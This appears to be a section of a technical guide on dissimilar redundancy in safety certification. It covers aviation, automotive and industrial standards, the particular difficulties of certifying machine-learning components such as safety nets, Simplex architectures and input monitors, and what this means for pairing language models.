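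## Dissimilar redundancy in safety certification

Aircraft, cars and chemical plants often use two or more components of deliberately different design for one function, a practice called dissimilar redundancy. Builders usually have to persuade a certifier that the components are unlikely to fail together. Certifiers give some credit for different designs, but they rarely let anyone multiply the failure rates of two complex programs as if they failed independently. They are even more cautious about AI, and most of their guidance so far covers neural networks that do one job and don't change in use.

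### How aviation treats redundant components

Aviation engineers assign an assurance level to each function and to each piece of hardware or software that performs it. The level depends on the worst effect of a failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. Higher levels require more thorough development and checking. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's memorandum *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) describes the aim as adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected mistakes in requirements, design and implementation.

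EASA explains in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, which can break at random, but don't put a number on the reliability of software. An assurance level is therefore not a failure rate. For software, engineers rely on careful development and on common-mode analysis, a search for anything that could make several components fail at once.

#### Airspeed as an example

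The main guidelines for dividing a function between components are ARP4754B, known in Europe as ED-79B. For the display of airspeed, the steps would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers ask how the function can fail and how serious each failure would be. Suppose they decide that a wrong airspeed on every display, with no warning, would be catastrophic.
2. They set a target. On a large airliner, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it.
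3. They choose a design. One channel calculates airspeed from the air pressure in forward-facing tubes. Another estimates it from the aircraft's weight, its acceleration and the angle of its wings to the air. The system warns the pilots if the two results differ.
4. They assign assurance levels. A component that performs the function alone needs level A. Two independent components can have levels A and C, or B and B.
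5. They carry out the common-mode analysis. Ice can block several identical pressure tubes at once, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009. The two channels might also share a power supply, a compiler or a technician who makes the same mistake on both.
6. They test the finished system and check that the independence they assumed still holds.

Step 4 depends on what kind of independence the engineers can show. Functional independence means that the components have different sets of requirements, so a mistake in one set is unlikely to appear in the other. Item development independence means that the components have different designs, or that different people or tools built them from the requirements.

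If two teams write code in different languages from the same requirements, and those requirements contain a wrong formula for air density, both programs will make the same error. The code can receive the reduced levels because the teams worked separately, but the requirements still need level A. Ethereum's clients had the same problem on Sepolia, where their separate code followed the same faulty rule.

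Engineers get little certification credit for writing one program several times. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers normally add separate versions as extra protection, after each version has met the usual objectives for its level. The standard's reason is that the dissimilarity between two versions usually can't be measured. The standard also warns that comparing versions can make a system lose its function more often, because the comparison can react to small, harmless differences.

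### Cars and industrial plants

The road vehicle standard, ISO 26262, also has levels from A to D, but there D is the strictest. Engineers can split a level D safety requirement between two elements at level B, or between one at C and one at A. They first have to show that neither element can make the other fail and that both are unlikely to fail from a common cause. Running the same software twice does not normally meet this condition.

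The industrial standard, IEC 61508, lets engineers put a number on common causes. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting its partner too. If each of two sensors fails with probability p, then in simplified form:

chance that both fail ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing (p) and 5% of failures have a cause that disables both (β), both sensors fail about 51 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. Adding the second sensor therefore makes total failure about 20 times less likely, rather than the 1,000 times that independence would give.

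Engineers choose β by scoring a design on questions about separation, diversity, maintenance, training and the environment. For sensors, β is usually between 1% and 10%. By comparison, language model B in the earlier example shared half its failures with model A, some of them by chance.

The scoring method covers only hardware failures. For design mistakes, IEC 61508 allows two sufficiently independent elements together to be rated at most one level higher than each could be alone.

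### Why machine learning strains the rules

Engineers can write an overall requirement for a neural network, such as keeping its airspeed estimate within three knots of the true value. But the network's behavior in any particular situation depends on its training examples. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behavior cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

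Some ordinary checks are much less useful for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot trace individual weights back to requirements. Software testers also measure how much of the code their tests have run, but a neural network computes every neuron on every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

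Training data define part of a network's requirements, so two networks trained on the same data can share a requirements error even if separate teams built them. Suppose two teams each train a network to estimate airspeed from the same recorded flights. The labels, which are the airspeeds the networks learn to reproduce, came from pressure tubes that read five knots too high when the aircraft flew slowly. Both networks therefore learn to overestimate low airspeeds by the same amount. A conventional channel with the same kind of tube would make the same mistake, so all three would agree and the pilots would get no warning.

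Testing the networks on more of the same recordings would not reveal the problem, because the test would score wrong answers as correct when they matched the wrong labels. Engineers who want credit for using two different networks would therefore need evidence about everything that shaped them.

| What the networks might share | How it could make both airspeed estimates wrong | Evidence that would help |
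|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Nobody recorded flights in heavy icing | Separate flight campaigns, each covering the conditions of use |
| Labels | The reference instrument had a calibration error | Different reference instruments, or an audit against a more accurate one |
| Sensors | One faulty wing-angle sensor feeds both networks | Separate sensors that work in different ways |
| Architecture | Both networks react too slowly to sudden gusts | A comparison of their errors on the same difficult inputs |
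| Training tools | A library bug drops rare examples, or a conversion tool rounds too coarsely | Different tools, and tests of the networks after conversion |
| Hardware | The same type of chip has the same design fault | Different processors, and tests on the equipment that will fly |

Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to run on limited aircraft hardware. This conversion can subtly change the networks, so two quite different networks could acquire the same defect from a shared converter.

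Of the six rows, data collection and labels probably deserve the most attention. A developer can easily switch to a different architecture by changing a few lines of code and training again, but the new network learns from the same examples. Collecting new data in a second flight campaign with new instruments is expensive.

#### Testing whether errors are correlated

In its concept paper, EASA tells applicants who duplicate a function to improve reliability that they should make sure they get the expected improvement, for example "by checking that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors". EASA considers the traditional methods sufficient for items without machine learning.

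Passing the check is weak evidence of independence when failures are rare. Suppose two networks each make a dangerous error on 1 in 1,000 inputs, and engineers test them on 100,000. If the errors are independent, the expected number of joint failures is 0.1, so the engineers will probably see none. But by the rule of three, seeing none means the true joint failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the rate expected under independence. Even at that rate, the error correlation (phi) would be only about 0.03, which most people would call uncorrelated.

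EASA also asks for an estimate of how often the component fails, which aviation engineers don't supply for ordinary software. One method it suggests starts with the network's error rate on data used in development and adds an allowance for how much worse the network may do on new data. EASA cautions that the result is an average. If two networks both fail mostly in icing, multiplying their averages would understate how often they fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

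Opinions differ on whether to assign a trained model a failure rate. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a working group's presentation of a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, which seems hard to assess without some kind of error rate.

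#### Redundant perception networks

Redundancy is a natural fit for perception networks, which interpret images and other sensor data, because their failures can be dangerous and hard to predict. IEC 61508 has a table for common-cause failures in hardware, but no standard has one for how often two perception networks miss the same obstacle. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research showing that replicated or diverse software remains exposed to correlated and design-level faults, which are common in learned components. They prefer to combine different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

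A manufacturer that wants credit for two perception networks would itself have to measure how often they fail together. Average driving or flying is a poor test, because the networks are most likely to fail together in rare conditions such as low sun, snow or an unusual vehicle. The test set has to include enough examples of each.

Checking several frames of video can't replace a second component. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, studied a network that looks for other aircraft in camera images, along with the conventional tracking software that would use its output. Tracking software can ignore an error in one frame, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a network that misses a white aircraft against a cloud will probably miss it for several seconds.

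### What aviation regulators accept

EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance. For networks trained on labeled data, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components "do not include IDAL A or B" items, where IDAL (item development assurance level) is the level of a particular piece of hardware or software. For networks trained on unlabeled data, it accepts only level D. EASA explains that experience is limited and that nobody has yet settled how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

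EASA states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A constituent is one or more learned models together with the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and outputs. Under the usual rules, two independent level C components can perform a function whose failure would be hazardous. But if engineers put two networks inside one level B constituent, both networks stay at level B, and EASA does not yet accept networks at that level.

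The wording is less clear about networks in separate constituents, because EASA allows constituents to have different levels. It may therefore permit a learned channel at level C beside a conventional one at level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the policy more strictly, saying that a learned component gets no reduction simply for being part of a larger system.

On either reading, two networks could not run the airspeed display by themselves. For a catastrophic failure, the only available combinations are levels A and C or levels B and B, and both include at least one component above level C.

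EASA accepts that a system's design can make up for some weaknesses in a learned component. Engineers may add protections if they can't fully explain a network or meet the objectives for its training. But they can't use EASA's separate measures for remaining AI risk to excuse an incomplete safety assessment.

#### The draft standard

ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324, is meant to give regulators on both sides of the Atlantic a common standard. The August 2025 draft from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only networks that are trained on labeled data before deployment and don't change afterwards. The draft goes no higher than level C for aircraft. For air traffic software, which uses other scales, it goes one level higher than EASA's concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group, which includes regulators, had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

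The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the group aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

#### Other work in Europe and the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, who can ignore the recommendation. Collins chose a low-criticality (level D) function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without much risk. Being only one part of the software did not loosen the usual assurance requirements for the network.

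EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says these respond to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. The NPA was the first of the proposal's two stages, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

In June 2026 EASA followed with a draft of the next concept paper, which it says adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that act with a person monitoring remotely or not present at all. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September EASA was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA has said it will revisit the 2024 limits as experience grows, so applicants should check the latest text before choosing a design.

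### Pairing a network with a conventional component

Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by pairing a learned component with a conventional one they can verify by ordinary means. The safety case can then rest mainly on the conventional component. If that component is simple enough, Littlewood and Rushby's argument about a second channel that may have no faults can also apply.

#### Safety nets

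A safety net is a table of the inputs on which a network is known to be wrong, with the right answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Designers calculate the best advice for each combination of distance, direction, speed and other values, and store the results in a table. For ACAS X, the next generation of collision avoidance, the raw table takes hundreds of gigabytes, and even a greatly reduced version of one part exceeds 2 gigabytes, but a current flight computer has only 512 megabytes of memory.

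A network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong. Building and using a safety net involves three steps:

1. Engineers run the trained network on every entry in the original table.
2. They store each entry that the network gets wrong in a smaller table.
3. In flight, the system looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

If the original table has 10 million entries and the network is right on 97% of them, the safety net has to store the other 300,000. Christensen and colleagues reached at least 97% with networks of three to five hidden layers. Their complete systems were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice.

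Engineers build the safety net directly from the network's errors, so the two never fail together on the tested entries. A second network might be wrong on some of the same entries as the first. Engineers can build the safety net this way only because the original table is a complete specification, with one right answer for each entry.

The guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the original table's advice, so the system will repeat any bad advice in it. The check also covers only the points in the table, while real aircraft are usually between them. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions instead of points, but only for a reduced problem with fixed speeds. The tables in the 2026 experiments were also simplified, and those for full systems are up to 10,000 times larger.

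#### Simplex

Computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. The capable controller normally runs the system, but the simple one takes over if the system approaches an unsafe state.

Perception Simplex applies this to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. Learned software does most of the driving, while a conventional program looks for obstacles in measurements from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

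y ≥ kx + b

The values of k and b depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 meters. The program will then detect anything at least a meter tall within 40 meters. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 meters per second squared, it can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 64 kilometers per hour. Above that speed, the guarantee no longer holds for an obstacle one meter tall.

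The conventional program can only bring the car to a full stop, so it may do so unnecessarily. Bansal and colleagues' newer design, Synergistic Simplex, tells the learned software which safety limit its plan would break and lets it propose another. If the new plan also fails the checker's test, the safe fallback takes over.

Their proof that the car always takes a safe action holds regardless of the quality of the learned software. It assumes that the checker never approves an unsafe action, that the car starts in a state from which a safe action is available, and that conditions stay within those for which engineers designed the safety layer. If heavy rain made the lidar less reliable than the formula allows, the proof would no longer apply.

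The new design also lets the safety layer use some results from the learned software, such as the position of lane markings. Safety standards usually prohibit this, and the researchers work out when it is acceptable. One of their cases covers independent functions, which they define as functions with no flow of information from one to the other. This is weaker than failure independence, because lane detection and obstacle detection can meet the definition and still fail together when the sun blinds a shared camera.

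#### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks a component while it operates and responds when it detects a possible problem. EASA expects learned components to have monitors that detect inputs outside the conditions engineers designed the components for. For the airspeed network, an ordinary program can check that the weight, acceleration and wing angle are each within the tested range.

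EASA warns that this is much harder for images and language, which have too many possible inputs to describe with a few ranges. The monitor may then need to be a learned model itself. If engineers train it on the same data as the main network, it may share the network's blind spots and report that an unfamiliar scene is normal.

### What this means for language models

Certifiers wrote these rules for models that do one defined job. Nobody could use them to certify a general language model in its usual form, for several reasons:

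- **Training.** Developers train language models partly on unlabeled text and often with reinforcement learning. The draft standard covers neither, and EASA's 2024 concept paper leaves reinforcement learning and large language models for later.
- **Operating conditions.** An aviation applicant has to define the situations in which a model will work. A chatbot's users can ask it anything.
- **Fixed versions.** A certified network stays the same, and changing the computer it runs on requires a new analysis. A customer who reaches a model through a vendor's interface often controls neither.
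- **Data.** Most vendors don't disclose enough about their training data for a customer to fill in the evidence table above for two models.

A company can solve part of this by running an open-weight model on its own hardware and limiting it to one task, such as sorting maintenance reports into set categories. The company could then keep the model version fixed, define the inputs and build its own test set, but it still couldn't show that two such models learned from different text.

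A second language model may still be useful. EASA's limits reflect a lack of experience and accepted methods, and they apply to functions whose failure could injure or kill people. A company that can tolerate one wrong answer in 1,000 can test for that rate directly, and it may find that comparing two models is worth the cost. But it can't use different vendor names as evidence of a much lower failure rate.

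Engineers in certified industries may also use language models as tools before any aircraft contains one. EASA told the 2026 conference that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An engineer could therefore have a language model draft test cases for the airspeed software, then personally check each one against the requirements. If a second language model did the checking instead, the engineer would need evidence that it doesn't misread the requirements in the same way as the first.
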